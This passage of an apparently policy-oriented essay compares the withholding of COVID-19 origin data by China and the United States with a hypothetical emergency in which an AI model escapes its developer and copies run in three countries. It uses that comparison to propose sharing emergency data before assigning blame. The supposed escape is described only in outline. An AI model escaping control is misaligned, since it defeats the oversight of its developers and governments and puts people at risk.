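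| Details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets and of the farms that supplied them | Chinese authorities | Not provided |
| Staff health records and safety audits from Wuhan laboratories | Chinese authorities and laboratories | Refused |
| Data behind American intelligence assessments | US government | Not provided |
| Data behind a German intelligence assessment | German government | Germany said its report was unfinished |

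The United States also withheld information, as the last two rows show, though China had far more of the relevant evidence. Washington accused Beijing of concealment while declining to show the WHO the basis for its own assessments, possibly to protect its sources.

Politics affected even a panel of independent scientists. Its members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the group not to list them as authors, and a fourth member made the same request and resigned. *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature* by 23 of the original 27 members, repeats that certainty is impossible without the missing data.

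### How sure Washington was, and what Beijing answered

US intelligence agencies have disagreed throughout about the origin of COVID-19. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured natural exposure to an animal. They did so with low confidence, which means they leaned that way on thin or conflicting information. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide.

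*The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that is sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes a Council memo from January 2025. By then the CIA and the Department of Energy leaned towards a research-related incident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. Four agencies and the Council still thought an animal was the more likely source.

The White House was much less cautious. On 18 April 2025 it launched a website saying the virus had come from a laboratory leak in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Covid-19 originated in US in response to Trump's claim* (2025). Twelve days later Beijing published its white paper, which said China had shared information "without reservation" and that the study of the origin within China "has ended". It accused Washington of concealing information and blaming China for its own failures. It also suggested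 the virus may have appeared in the United States before it did in China, according to China Daily.

Beijing overstated its case too. The white paper says the US Director of National Intelligence found that the Wuhan institute maintained strict biosecurity, but the director's 2023 report said that some researchers there had probably not taken adequate precautions.

The dispute has since spread to American institutions. In June 2026 the US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said showed links between US-funded research and the Wuhan institute, and accused the former health official Anthony Fauci of lying to Congress. Fauci has denied misleading lawmakers, and nobody had independently verified the documents, according to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*.

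The most useful American finding for an AI emergency is the Council's 2021 judgment that Beijing was hindering the inquiry partly because it did not know where an investigation might lead, and partly because it was frustrated that other countries were using the issue to put pressure on it. A government can therefore hide data without knowing whether it is guilty. An American administration that did not yet know how a model had escaped might do the same.

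### What scientists kept sharing

Zhang and Holmes's release of the genome had the largest effect on the early response. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), David Reddy, who heads an international association of drug companies, said early access to the genome helped scientists develop a vaccine so quickly. The American company Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within two days of the release, without needing a sample from Wuhan.

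Officials cooperated for a while as well. In January 2020 the US government offered to send its own disease experts, but Beijing did not accept. In February it let in a WHO team whose 25 members included Americans and a Russian. The team spent nine days visiting hospitals, laboratories and transport hubs, and the WHO published its findings that month. It was assigned to study the disease and the response, but not the origin.

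Beijing let in that team about seven weeks after the first notice, but the mission on the virus's origin did not start work until January 2021. This suggests that governments admit outsiders more readily when the visitors are not looking for someone to blame. The evidence is imperfect because relations had also become much worse by 2021. President Trump had started calling the disease the "Chinese virus" in March 2020, and in April he suspended American funding for the WHO.

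Chinese and American scientists continued to write papers together in spring 2020. Many already knew one another, used the same databases and journals, and could advance their careers by publishing first. They could also send results abroad without ministers from rival governments having to talk. But in April at least two Chinese universities posted notices requiring central government officials to approve papers on the origin of the virus. Scientists could still publish fairly freely on treatments, so the controls were tightest on research that might lead to blame.

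AI engineers have some of the same advantages, because they read one another's papers and use the same open models. But an engineer at an AI laboratory usually works for a company that treats its models as trade secrets. Zhang could release the virus's genome because he had it in his own laboratory and was willing to risk punishment. An engineer who posted an escaped model's logs might break a contract as well as defy a government.

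### A pandemic treaty that nobody can sign

The WHO's member states tried to fix some of these problems in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025, but they left the hardest part, the sharing of samples and genetic data, to an annex. Wealthier countries want laboratories to get data quickly and easily. Poorer countries had to wait for vaccines during the pandemic, so they want guaranteed access to the products that companies develop from their data.

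Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. They ended another round on 13 November without a final text and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reports that the agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex.

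The United States will not be part of this system. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, and it rejected the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. In February 2020 the WHO gave American experts a way into China that Beijing would accept. That would be harder to arrange now, and no comparable body exists for AI incidents.

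The dispute over the annex also suggests that a state sharing AI data would want something in return. Beijing might give Washington logs from Guizhou only if the American laboratory promised to share any way it found to disable the model.

### How far the comparison holds

Data about COVID-19 was most valuable in January 2020, when publishing it was also most embarrassing. The same would be true of information about an escaped AI model in the first hours after its escape. An American laboratory could help most by describing what the model could do and how it got out, before its lawyers knew whether the company was to blame.

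A rogue AI would leave less time to overcome that reluctance. Nine days was a serious delay in a pandemic, but copies of a model could spread around the world in that time. The private companies that hold many of the logs would also fear lawsuits and lost customers and might withhold them, so a president who wanted to share the evidence might not have it.

A government would, however, find it harder to stop other countries from studying a rogue AI. In January 2020 foreign scientists depended on China for the virus's genome until infected people travelled abroad. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January and could then study the virus directly. In the hypothetical case, copies of the AI are already running in three countries, and each government can examine those on its own territory. The company that trained the model would still hold the records of its safety tests and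 staff warnings, the closest equivalent to the Wuhan laboratories' records.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing all its data would bring a government help worth 50, but there is a 40 percent chance that the data would prove it at fault and make it lose 200. Sharing then has an expected value of 50 − 80 = −30, so hiding the data is better if nobody else can discover the fault. If others have an even chance of discovering it anyway, hiding the data has an expected loss of 40 (half of 80), so sharing is better.

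### Sharing first and investigating later

Governments could share more by separating the data needed to stop the incident from the data needed to judge who caused it. In the example, suppose an emergency package provided help worth 45 and had only a 10 percent chance of proving fault. After subtracting the expected loss from blame, sharing it would be worth 45 − 20 = 25, so even a government that feared blame would have reason to send it. The package could contain file fingerprints, network addresses and known ways to stop the model. Governments could hold test results and staff emails for a later inquiry.

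Other industries already separate sharing data from assigning blame to some extent. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators should try to prevent further accidents and not apportion blame. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify others and share basic technical data when a nuclear accident could affect them. The convention leaves liability to other agreements.

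The separation would never be complete. The records of the 174 patients could have helped doctors understand how the disease spread and helped investigators look for its source. Likewise, details of the flaw that let a model escape might help defenders see what to repair and also show that its developer had ignored a warning.

Governments would also struggle to promise that a country would not be punished for sharing data early. In March 2025 an American court ordered China to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion for losses connected with the pandemic. Beijing rejects the judgment, but it would have reason to doubt an American president's assurance that nobody would sue over an escaped Chinese model. An amnesty would also mean that a government planning a disguised attack no longer had to fear a later inquiry. Governments could more realistically agree on a date for the inquiry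 and keep its questions out of the emergency exchange.

The emergency response could destroy evidence that the inquiry would need. Chinese officials closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, a sensible health measure, but by the time they sampled the animals there, many had probably gone. Engineers who wipe a data centre to remove a rogue AI could erase the record of how it arrived. They should first copy the logs and give the other governments a fingerprint of the sealed copy. They would need to do this in the first hours, because the fingerprint could not expose changes made before the copy was sealed.
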